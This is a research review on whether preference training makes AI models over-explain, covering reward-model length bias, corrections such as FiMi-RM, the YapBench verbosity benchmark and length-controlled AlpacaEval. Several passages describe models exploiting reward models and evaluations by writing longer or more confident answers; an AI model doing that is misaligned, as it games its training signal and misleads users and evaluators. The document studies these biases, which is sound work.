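Repetition did affect students' confidence. Students who reread the text overestimated their later test scores by about 5 percentage points after the first reading and by 11 points after rereading. The overestimate rose from 8 to 15 points for students given the plain outline, but stayed at 6 for those who filled in blanks, perhaps because they noticed what they did not know. Students also reported enjoying both kinds of outline more than rereading, so their enjoyment was a poor guide to how much they learned from the outlines.

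### Finding the right answer in a reply

People often use an assistant to make a decision, and a correct reply helps only if they can identify the part that matters. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each person read a medical scenario, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the conditions that might be responsible. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

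When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots. People with chatbots chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

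Part of the problem was that people left out important information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. But people also overlooked correct suggestions. Depending on the model, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations. So in at least three cases out of ten, the chatbot named a relevant condition but the user's final answer didn't include one.

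Extra material could have contributed to this. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, 38.7% of them correct, so they were barely better than the models at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. In two of the 30 conversations, the model also expanded on a term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia".

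However, a doctor would also consider several conditions, and a shorter list would have helped only if the model had removed incorrect diagnoses. Bean and colleagues did not vary the length of the replies, so their trial cannot show whether shorter ones would have led to better decisions. They collected the data in 2024, and today's models may ask better questions and make fewer wrong suggestions. But the models in the trial already had enough medical knowledge to do far better than their users did, so more knowledge alone might not solve the problem.

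### Whether any study isolates extra detail

The table shows whether each study held the core content fixed, and what prevents it from isolating the effect of extra detail.

| Study | Comparison | Same core content? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Human summaries and longer AI ones | No | Different writers, wording and choice of facts |
| Guidroz and colleagues | Original and simplified texts | Nearly | Changed the wording instead of adding detail |
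| Chan and colleagues | Expert summaries and shorter personalized ones | No | Conversation before reading, and a fixed order |
| Furniturewala and colleagues | Conversations with more or less explanation | No | Amount of explanation not controlled |
| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | Search engine and chatbot | No | Different sources and ways of reading |
| Lepennetier and colleagues | Document and conversations, with or without self-explanation | No | Different content and activities |
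| Klopukh | Rereading a text and studying it with an outline | Yes | Tested only repetition, against more repetition |
| Bean and colleagues | Chatbots and people's usual sources | No | Length of replies not varied |

Guidroz and colleagues also gave some participants both the original and the simplified text. Results from this group could show whether redundancy harms understanding, but the paper's main results compare only participants who saw one version.

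*Reading Is Not Using* (2026) made the necessary comparison with AI models as the readers. The models judged companies from financial disclosures. The researchers kept the information about the company fixed and surrounded it with filler, up to a total of 128,000 tokens. They didn't compare a short excerpt with the company's full annual report because the full report contains facts that should change a careful reader's judgment. They also varied whether the filler came before or after the important part. Filler alone shifted the models' judgments.

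Likewise, a long chat reply may lead to a different decision from a short one because it contains a caveat that the reader is right to take seriously. But AI models cannot substitute for the people who read those replies. When Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with models playing the patients, the models named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their performance on a scenario was unrelated to that of real people.

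No one appears to have tested experimentally whether adding interesting but irrelevant details, or unneeded elaboration, to an AI-written answer affects how well people understand it when the core content stays the same. The third premise therefore lacks direct evidence, though such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. For now, the main reason to believe it is that some extra detail harms readers' understanding of human-written texts, and these studies give no sign that people read AI-written text in a fundamentally different way.

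## How preference training comes to reward longer answers

The argument's fourth premise is that preference training rewards the kind of detail that harms understanding. This premise combines the claim that training rewards length with the claim that it rewards seductive detail in particular. Researchers have studied the first claim closely for several years but have paid far less attention to the second.

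### From choices to scores

A reward model gives each answer a number, but the people who supply its training data only say which of two answers they prefer. Developers usually connect the two with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons. Under this formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

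P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function. The probability is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2.

The penalty, or loss, for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss as small as possible.

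Suppose raters see many pairs of equally good answers about why ice floats, and they choose the longer one 60% of the time. The loss is smallest when the formula also gives the longer answer a 60% chance of being chosen, which requires a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The average loss is then 0.673, compared with 0.693 if the reward model scored both answers equally and 0.713 if the gap were 1. Training therefore gives the longer answer about 0.41 more reward than an equally good shorter one.

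The 60% is close to the rate in real datasets. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the longer answer was preferred in 59.78% of its test pairs from OpenAssistant, a public preference dataset. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports 58% for the Anthropic data it used. But the answers in these pairs were not equally good, so some of the longer ones deserved to be preferred.

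### From scores to longer answers

Optimization can turn a mild preference for longer answers, such as 60 to 40, into a large increase in length. The simplest method is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose a model writes 16 equally good answers whose lengths follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 60. If the reward rises with length, the top-scored answer is always the longest. The longest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected answers average about 406 words. They would be just as long if raters had chosen the longer answer only 51% of the time, because selection depends on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them.

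Differences in quality weaken this effect. If length and reward are only partly correlated, the expected increase shrinks in proportion to the correlation. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured this correlation among answers to the same question for five reward models. The average absolute correlation was 0.10. With a correlation of +0.10, the best of 16 answers would average about 311 words instead of 406.

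Training can lengthen answers more than selection does. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the ideal result, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

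Two random answers in the example differ by about 68 words on average. If a reward gap of 0.41 corresponds to those 68 words, each word adds about 0.006 to the reward. For a normal distribution, the formula gives an increase in mean length of 0.006 × 60² / β. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the mean rises by about 216 words, to 516. A real model's answers would probably lengthen less, since training usually stops earlier and the reward doesn't keep rising at the same rate.

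Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. For both the preferred and the rejected answer, it measures how much the model's probability of writing that answer has changed since training began. The difference between the two changes, measured on a logarithmic scale and multiplied by β, replaces the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. A preference for longer answers in the data therefore affects the model in the same way as it would with a separate reward model.

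Singhal and colleagues described the link between length and reward in 2023, and Park and colleagues studied it in DPO in 2024. In Zhao and colleagues' more recent experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the answers selected as the best of 8 by an ordinary reward model averaged 148 tokens. After DPO training on preferences from the same reward model, the model's answers averaged 254 tokens.

### How strongly reward models favor length

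Cai and colleagues tested whether reward models judge answers by how well those answers fit the question. They trained six reward models, then replaced each test question with the words "empty prompt" or with an unrelated question. The models still agreed with the human choice 56% to 65% of the time, compared with 56% to 64% with the real question. The researchers attribute this result to answer length, which was strongly related to the scores. Other features that don't depend on the question, such as fluent writing, could explain part of it.

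Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, or 75 words. Above that, the curve became much flatter and sometimes fell slightly. If this holds for other reward models, length bias mostly encourages a model to turn a one-sentence answer into a paragraph. It provides much less incentive to go from 300 words to 400, as in the example. But most answers in their data were fairly short, so the curve provides little evidence about very long ones.

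Some newer reward models are biased against longer answers. Fein and colleagues took correct answers to school math problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model pad them to an average of 477. They compared each version with an incorrect answer of ordinary length. An older reward model did no better than chance with the original answers, but chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer reward models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

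But newer reward models don't always favor brevity. On a broader benchmark, the rank correlation between length and reward was 0.27 for one of them, compared with 0.61 for the older model. Reward models might penalize wordiness in math solutions but not in answers to open questions. All five reward models are publicly available, and the companies behind the major assistants may train theirs differently.

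### Fitting and removing the length effect

The simplest correction is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each additional token. This assumes a straight-line relationship, so it corrects too little for some lengths and too much for others. Zhao and colleagues designed a method called FiMi-RM to learn the shape of the relationship first. It has three stages:

1. They train an ordinary reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and let it develop a length bias.
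2. They train a second, much smaller model to predict the reward from the length alone. It never sees the text, so its predictions show how much of the reward length can account for.
3. They continue training the reward model with two goals. It must still predict which answers people prefer, but its scores should have as little correlation as possible with the small model's predictions.

In the third stage, the two models alternate every eight steps, so the small model can detect any length effect that remains after the reward model changes.

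The table compares the corrected reward model with an ordinary one. The first three rows show how often each agreed with human choices. The win rates show how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those of the model before preference training.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | Gemma2-9B, ordinary | Gemma2-9B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.8% | 66.4% | 67.3% |
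| Agreement when people preferred the longer answer | 80.7% | 73.6% | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| Agreement when people preferred the shorter answer | 56.9% | 65.7% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Tokens per answer, best of 8 | 148 | 125 | 179 | 123 |
| Tokens per answer, DPO | 254 | 174 | 267 | 189 |
| Win rate, best of 8 | 73.8% | 76.4% | 65.8% | 67.8% |
| Win rate, DPO | 61.7% | 67.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% |

When people had preferred the shorter answer, the ordinary Gemma reward model agreed with them slightly less than half the time. The correction fixed most of this imbalance with little change in overall agreement. After DPO, answers were about 30% shorter and won more often, even though GPT-4, which judged them, tends to favor longer answers. Length-adjusted win rates also rose. However, no people judged the final answers, and nobody tested how well readers understood them.

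### Varying length and content separately

FiMi-RM treats everything that length can predict as bias. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) instead creates training pairs that separate length from content. The researchers started with 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers. Some rewrites kept the meaning but changed the length, for example by adding or deleting filler and repeated sentences. Others kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing details or substituting other information.

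The first kind of rewrite tests whether an answer won because of its length. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer about ice to a short one. If the long answer loses after being cut to the length of the short one with its meaning unchanged, it probably won because of its extra words. Kim and colleagues counted a comparison as length-biased if more than half of such rewrites reversed the result. By this test, 47% of the comparisons that the longer answer had won were biased. This figure comes from a small, older reward model.

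For the biased comparisons, the reward model was trained to prefer the originally rejected answer to a shortened version of the winning one. It was also trained to prefer original answers to equally long versions with worse content. This produced about 412,000 comparisons in total.

The test used pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and included only pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original reward model matched people's choices on only 25% of these pairs. After the correction, it matched them on 49%, which is much better but only about what chance would give. On a general benchmark, accuracy rose only from 49% to 51%. The correction seems to have removed the preference for length without making the reward model better at identifying good answers.

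Even so, a language model trained with the corrected reward model wrote answers 45% shorter than those of a model trained with the original. Its win rate against Llama 2 rose from 28% to 33%.

The same experiment gives some evidence that preference training is not the main cause of long answers. Training with the biased reward model left the average length almost unchanged. The answers had already become about 50% longer in the previous stage, when the model learned to imitate example answers. An assistant may therefore be wordy partly because it learned from wordy examples.

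### Side effects of shorter answers

A reward model can favor several superficial features at once, so discouraging one may encourage another. Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small Llama model with a fixed penalty per token. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence scores became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (the AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.65).

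One likely reason is that expressing doubt makes an answer longer. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already give lower scores to answers that begin with something like "I'm not entirely sure". A length penalty further favors answers without such phrases. Losing them could be worse for a reader than padding, because a warning that the answer might be wrong is often one of its most useful details.

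Developers might not notice a problem like this. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting reward bias and found none with enough published evidence to show that the bias had disappeared without moving to another feature. They also retested one correction for length that had seemed successful. It reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers, but among answers to the same question, the four newer reward models now favored shorter ones. The second result matters more for training, because the model learns which of several answers to the same question scores best.

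### When longer answers deserve to win

People may choose longer answers because those answers contain more of what they need. Fein and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Hu and colleagues separate an answer's desirability from the amount of information it contains, and argue that a simple false association with length does not explain the bias well. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that human preferences may depend partly on length. People often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one, and sometimes they ask for detail. A correction that removes all correlation with length would therefore also remove part of what people want.

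The right length also depends on the question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier corrections for length made reward models less accurate by ignoring this, and they propose adjusting how length affects the reward for each request. This fits the evidence that the same relevant example can help a beginner and slow down an expert.

Raters' instructions also matter. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons from raters instructed to prefer answers made clearer by relevant explanations, mark down irrelevant or repeated information, and choose the shorter answer when two were otherwise tied. If raters followed the last rule perfectly, it would reverse the length effect in the example about ice.

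Raters gave a short reason for each choice, and 31% of these reasons contained words about length or detail. This does not show whether raters favored more length and detail or less, because the words counted include "concise" and "verbose" as well as "thorough".

Careful guidelines do not guarantee concise answers. Wang and colleagues compare a model's answers to the same prompt before and after they trained it with a reward model based on this data. The prompt asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music with letters. Before training, the model gave the tune immediately and then explained it. After training, it first described folk music, defined ABC notation and listed the meaning of more than ten symbols, including some that it said were uncommon in simple folk tunes. Someone who asks for ABC notation by name probably knows most of this. The model also wrongly said that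 an apostrophe raises a note by a semitone, when it raises it by an octave. This is only one example, but it shows how an explanation that seems relevant can delay what the user asked for.

### Padding and uncertainty

Models may also write more when they are unsure of the answer. A student who has forgotten why ice floats might write down everything they know about water and hope that it includes the reason. If assistants do something similar, correcting the reward model would not remove this cause of long answers, and length would sometimes be a sign that the answer is unreliable.

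Preference training could teach models to write long, confident answers instead of briefly saying they don't know. In Fein and colleagues' tests, all five reward models gave higher scores to wrong answers stated directly than to the same answers with an expression of doubt. When the correct answer expressed doubt, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues did not test whether training on such scores leads models to write longer, more confident answers.

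### Raters and users

The raters who compare answers for training may want different things from the people who use assistants. A rater may never need the information, so a longer answer takes only a little more time to read and can seem more complete. A user has to find the useful part and act on it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, offer some evidence that users object to long answers. They had people chat with one of six assistants for about ten minutes on any topic, then had an AI interviewer ask about the experience. In the 1,206 sessions they kept, people often complained about wordiness and, when suggesting improvements, often asked for more concise answers. One person said that "the bot talks too much". But others wanted more detailed or specific answers. The evidence is also limited to models from 2024 and early 2025.

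These interviews do not show that raters and users are different groups, because the participants were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where researchers often recruit raters. They gave the assistants an average of 4.58 out of 5 when the interviewer asked for a score. Their comments were much less positive, averaging 1.97 on a three-point scale when another AI model scored them. The same person can evidently rate an assistant highly and still find it too wordy, so how developers ask for feedback may matter as much as whom they ask.

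### Length and seductive detail

There is good evidence that preference training can reward length, although the effect varies between reward models, and developers can reduce or even reverse it. No published study appears to have tested whether reward models also give higher scores to answers with seductive details (interesting but irrelevant facts).

Recent tests of reward models cover many other features. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists verbosity (a preference for unnecessarily detailed or repetitive answers), hedging and agreement with the user. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) comes somewhat closer to testing seductive details, with answers rewritten to use more jargon or to mention many aspects of a topic without explaining any of them.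 Still, none of these features is a seductive detail like a striking fact about the *Titanic*. The filler and repetition in Kim and colleagues' rewrites are not seductive details either, because they are not interesting.

Preference training could either encourage or discourage irrelevant details. Many readers do not rate an explanation lower when it includes irrelevant neuroscience, and they might choose an answer with a fun fact because they enjoy it. But raters who follow guidelines like those of Wang and colleagues would mark down irrelevant information, which would train the reward model to penalize it.

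Researchers could easily test whether a reward model favors interesting but irrelevant detail. They could give it the plain answer about ice, a version with the sentence on the *Titanic*, and a version with an equally long but dull irrelevant sentence. If the interesting versions scored higher than the dull ones across many topics, the reward model would be favoring interest as well as length. Researchers could also look for this preference in existing human choices. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used a language model to label 24 features of the answers in 15,000 human comparisons, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. A similar analysis could include interesting but irrelevant detail as a feature.

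Seductive details could become more common even if raters don't specifically prefer them. When reward depends on length, an assistant gets about as much of it for a sentence about the *Titanic* as for an equally long one about burst pipes. Its choice between them would then depend on what it learned from other text and on the raters' other preferences.

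## How much current assistants over-explain

The argument's fifth premise is that current assistants produce the kind of detail that harms understanding. Researchers have measured how much text dozens of models add to simple answers, which is fairly easy to do. It is harder to tell how much of that text is seductive detail or unneeded elaboration, and most of the evidence on the newest models comes from the companies that sell them.

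### Excess length in YapBench

Borisov and colleagues published YapBench in January 2026. It has 304 prompts, each with a minimal sufficient answer, in three categories:

- 60 unclear messages, such as "help" or "42". The minimal answer is usually a short request for clarification.
- 126 factual questions with one short answer, such as "Who wrote 1984?"
- 118 requests for a single line of code, such as a command that counts the lines in a file.

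The score for each prompt is the reply's excess length in characters:

excess length = max(0, length of the reply − length of the minimal answer)

For one question, about the largest planet in our solar system, the minimal answer is "Jupiter", which scores 0. The reply "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." has 50 characters, 43 more than the minimal answer, so it scores 43. A reply shorter than the minimal answer also scores 0, so it cannot offset long replies to other questions.

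Borisov and colleagues took each model's median score within each category, so that a few very long replies would not dominate, and then averaged the three medians. They tested 76 models, counting some twice because they ran them with and without a reasoning mode. The table shows the scores, in characters, for a selection of these models. The last row gives the median of each column across all 76.

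| Model | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |
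| Middle of all 76 | 190 | 127 | 461 | 274 |

Every model's median excess was above zero in every category, so each exceeded the minimal answer on at least half of the prompts of each kind. For factual questions, the middle value was 127 characters, or about 20 words. But few readers would call all of this excess over-explaining. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 typically added about 50 characters to a factual answer, hardly more than it takes to put "Jupiter" in a full sentence.

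When asked about the largest planet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the tersest model overall, replied only "Jupiter". Other models added much more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Jupiter's diameter and said that all the other planets would fit inside it. Gemini 3 Pro listed "quick facts", including that Jupiter could hold about 1,300 Earths. DeepSeek V3.2 gave its size, mass and composition, mentioned the Great Red Spot and ended by repeating that Jupiter is the largest planet. The figures on size are elaboration, because they support the answer. The Great Red Spot is a seductive detail, and DeepSeek's repetition of the answer is redundancy.

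These additions were correct, but extra detail gives a model more chances to make mistakes. When the researchers asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km. It then added an unrequested claim that Pluto is larger, with a diameter of 2,377 km. A reader who missed the contradiction would have learned something false about Pluto.

### Limits of the benchmark

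YapBench measures length in characters, so its scores don't show whether extra detail harms understanding. A fun fact, a repeated sentence and an important warning of equal length add the same amount to the score. In one of its worked examples, the question is the freezing point of water in Celsius and the minimal answer is "0". A reply that also mentions the effects of pressure and impurities scores 146, though the remark about impurities could be the most useful part for someone about to salt an icy path.

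Borisov and colleagues also chose prompts for which a short answer is clearly enough, and nobody is likely to misunderstand the answer "Jupiter" because a sentence about the Great Red Spot follows it. Extra detail has more opportunity to do harm in answers to "why" questions, where the reader has to connect several ideas. These questions matter most to the argument, but they have no single minimal answer, so they do not fit the benchmark. A model that adds facts to one-word answers may well add them to explanations too, but YapBench does not test this. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts for which detail is helpful, so that the benchmark does not reward answers that are too short.

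The results may also differ from what people see in an app. The researchers sent each prompt to the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company can put before a user's message. They tested no models from 2026.

### What the extra text contains

Poddar and colleagues examined what the extra text was for, not just its length. They took 500 answers that ten models gave to questions from five datasets and assigned each stretch of text to one of their six categories.

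| Category | Share of the text |
|---|---|
| Minimal answer | about 42% |
| Additional helpful information | about 21% |
| Irrelevant text | about 18% |
| Reasoning or explanation | about 11.5% |
| Conversational text | about 5.2% |
| Redundant text | about 2% (the remainder) |

More than half of the text went beyond the minimal answer, but these shares are a poor guide to today's assistants. Most of the models were small, all are now old, and some often failed to stop writing. On one set of questions whose reference answers averaged 4 tokens, the two Phi-3 models' answers averaged more than 1,000. The irrelevant category includes unrelated or endlessly repeating text, and Phi-3 produced a lot of it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and several others wrote mostly minimal answers with a moderate amount of additional information.

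The reported share of redundant text, on the other hand, may be too low, because Poddar and colleagues ran the models they could download with a setting that discourages repetition. Ordinary chat products may not use that setting.

The 21% figure for additional helpful information matters most here, because newer models in the study wrote more such information and more explanation than older ones did. The category includes both elaboration and what other researchers might call seductive detail. It covers the remark that Paris is a center of art and culture, and would also cover a warning that changes what the reader does. Newer models therefore seem to write more material that could help or harm, depending on the reader, but nobody has measured how much of it is interesting but irrelevant.

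Poddar and colleagues also found that about 19% of the answers did not begin with the minimal answer, usually because conversational text came first. A greeting does the reader little harm. But students in the open-book test at Kent State were worse at finding main ideas in a fuller text, so an answer that starts further down may be harder to find.

### Long replies in longer conversations

Extra text may also affect the assistant's later replies, because the model takes its earlier replies as input when it writes each new one.

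In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. Another model played a user who revealed a task one piece at a time. In one task, the user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight. The user mentions only in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

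Each model attempted each task ten times. The researchers sorted those ten conversations by the model's average reply length and compared their scores, which run from 0 to 100. Because they compared conversations by the same model on the same task, the results do not simply reflect hard tasks needing long answers.

| Task | Shortest fifth | Longest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 55.3 | 42.5 |
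| Writing a database query | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| Solving a math problem | 62.9 | 56.1 |
| Writing a caption for a table | 25.0 | 21.8 |
| Summarizing documents | 15.4 | 10.3 |
| Writing commands for other software | 41.5 | 50.8 |
| Average | 40.7 | 35.6 |

Models did worse with longer replies on five of the six tasks. Laban and colleagues suggest that long replies contain more assumptions, which then confuse the model. For example, it might assume early on that no snowballs melt and calculate that Jay needs three hours. When the user mentions the melting, the model has to abandon that answer. (Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour, so he needs five hours.)

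Another of their results is consistent with this. In the code and math tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Guessing before the user has explained the task seems to be a bad strategy.

But failure could also have made the replies longer. A conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, and in several tasks the model's answers grew longer with each attempt, so unsuccessful conversations could accumulate more long replies. Laban and colleagues did not control reply length, so they could not separate the two explanations. Their scores also measure the quality of the model's work, not what a person understood.

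If their explanation is right, YapBench's results on unclear messages are more worrying than a full sentence about Jupiter. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave close to minimal answers to code and factual questions but added about 200 characters to a typical reply to an unclear message. When Gemini 3 Flash received only the number 42, it wrote about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, molybdenum, rainbows, Jackie Robinson and Spider-Man before asking what the user wanted. Such a reply makes the user read several irrelevant facts, which will still be in the model's context when the user asks the real question.

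### Whether training makes verbosity inevitable

The YapBench results give little evidence that newer assistants are wordier, even though preference training can reward length. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between release date and average excess length was 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation in excess length. With so few models, a correlation this small could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12).

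OpenAI's models became wordier and then more concise. Average excess length rose from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 51 for GPT-4 and 253 for GPT-4 Turbo. It then fell to 167 for GPT-4o, 101 for GPT-5 and 87 for GPT-5.2, with small increases for two versions in between. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on human preferences too, so preference training does not have to produce long answers to simple questions.

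The Chinese developer Z.ai's models changed even more, with the average falling from 1,427 characters for GLM-4.5 to 931 for GLM-4.6 and 66 for GLM-4.7. These figures are imprecise, and some of the earlier excess could be reasoning that the provider did not report separately from the answer. But the drop is so large that GLM-4.7 is very probably more concise than the earlier models.

Users can also ask for shorter answers. When Poddar and colleagues instructed models to give only the minimal answer, length fell by up to 88%, and the answers matched the reference answers better. That measure counts overlapping words and penalizes extra ones, so it would not detect the loss of a useful example. The result still shows that the models could give the basic answer without the additions.

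However, changing the length of responses can have unexpected effects. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a June 2025 update to o4-mini that was supposed to improve response length. OpenAI withdrew it within a week because automated monitoring detected more content flags. The notes do not explain the connection.

### Shorter answers as a selling point

OpenAI began to advertise concise answers in 2026. Its May 5 announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant*, introduced a new default model for ChatGPT and promised to reduce "verbosity and overformatting". In an example from the announcement, a user asks how to tell a coworker to "quit yapping". The new model's answer had 30.2% fewer words than its predecessor's, but this figure compares only one pair of answers.

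The example also shows what a shorter answer can lose. Both answers suggested five things to say to the coworker. The older model's usually explained why a suggestion would work and ended with a list of mistakes to avoid. The newer model's left out most of this detail but included a remark that people who talk too much usually mean no harm. OpenAI acknowledged that the older answer was more thorough but considered it too elaborate for a casual question.

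Although the new model used fewer words, it was evidently still tiring to read, and OpenAI soon revised it. The version released on May 28 had "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, one of the company's research leads said the first version had been "too bullet pilled".

Another revision in late June was meant to make the model more conversational and better at understanding the goal behind a question, according to *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (Gangwar, 2026). Understanding the goal should help an assistant choose relevant detail. Making the model more fun could add irrelevant detail if it relies on entertaining asides, but the announcement gives no evidence either way.

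Later updates also promised restraint. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced "more focused answers" for paying users. 9to5Mac quotes the company as saying the model would "avoid extra detail when it does not help". That aim fits the research on relevant detail better than a word limit does, because the right amount of detail depends on the reader and the question.

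Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the newest models, writes more concisely by default, and that OpenAI's November guide for developers suggests revisiting prompts that tell it to be concise. An instruction written for a wordier model might now make the model leave out detail that the reader needs.

These changes do not seem to reflect a new written policy on length. Between September 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI summarized four updates to its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. One update expanded the guidance on the default personality, but none of the summaries mentions the length of answers.

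Extra detail may also increasingly take forms other than text, which a benchmark that counts characters would miss. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 in ChatGPT has been able to add visuals and interactive elements to its answers since October, though it can still answer in plain text. A diagram of water molecules might explain better than a paragraph why ice floats. But a picture of the *Titanic* might do more harm than a sentence about it, since irrelevant illustrations had the largest effect on recall in Rey's meta-analysis.

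None of these product reports includes a test of what users understood. OpenAI did measure accuracy, and found that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions in areas such as medicine and law. OpenAI gave word and line counts for the shorter answers, along with its own opinion of which answer was better. It did not test whether people who read the shorter answer would handle the conversation with their coworker any better.

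## Scores that correct for answer length

OpenAI's word counts don't measure the quality of an answer. To judge quality, developers usually rely on evaluations in which each answer is scored by a person, by an AI judge or against a checklist. Many of these evaluations give longer answers higher scores, so a developer could raise an assistant's ranking by making it wordier. Since 2024, the people who run several well-known evaluations have tried to remove this advantage.

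### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval was a popular early test of chat models. A model answered 805 instructions, and an AI judge compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Both the judge and the baseline were versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score was its win rate, the average probability that the judge preferred its answer.

Models could easily raise this score by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told models either to answer "with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as they could without leaving out necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3% when it was told to be detailed and 22.9% when it was told to be concise.

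The researchers then estimated what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(model wins) = logistic(M + L + I)

M is the overall difference in quality between the model and the baseline. I adjusts for how difficult each instruction is. L is the effect of length:

L = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

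The regression estimates φ separately for each model. The tanh function levels off, so each additional word matters less as the gap in length grows.

The length-controlled win rate is the formula's prediction with L set to zero. For example, if M is −0.4, φ is 1, I is 0, and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, then L is about 0.76 and the answer has a 59% chance of winning. Setting L to zero lowers that chance to 40%.

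The table shows how win rates changed with the instruction, before and after the correction.

| Model | Original: concise | Original: no instruction | Original: detailed | Corrected: concise | Corrected: no instruction | Corrected: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
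| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction made the score much harder to inflate, though asking Claude 2.1 for more detail still raised its score. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers also still lost to its ordinary ones more than half the time. The judge may still have favored length, the concise answers may have left out something useful, or both, and the regression cannot separate these explanations.

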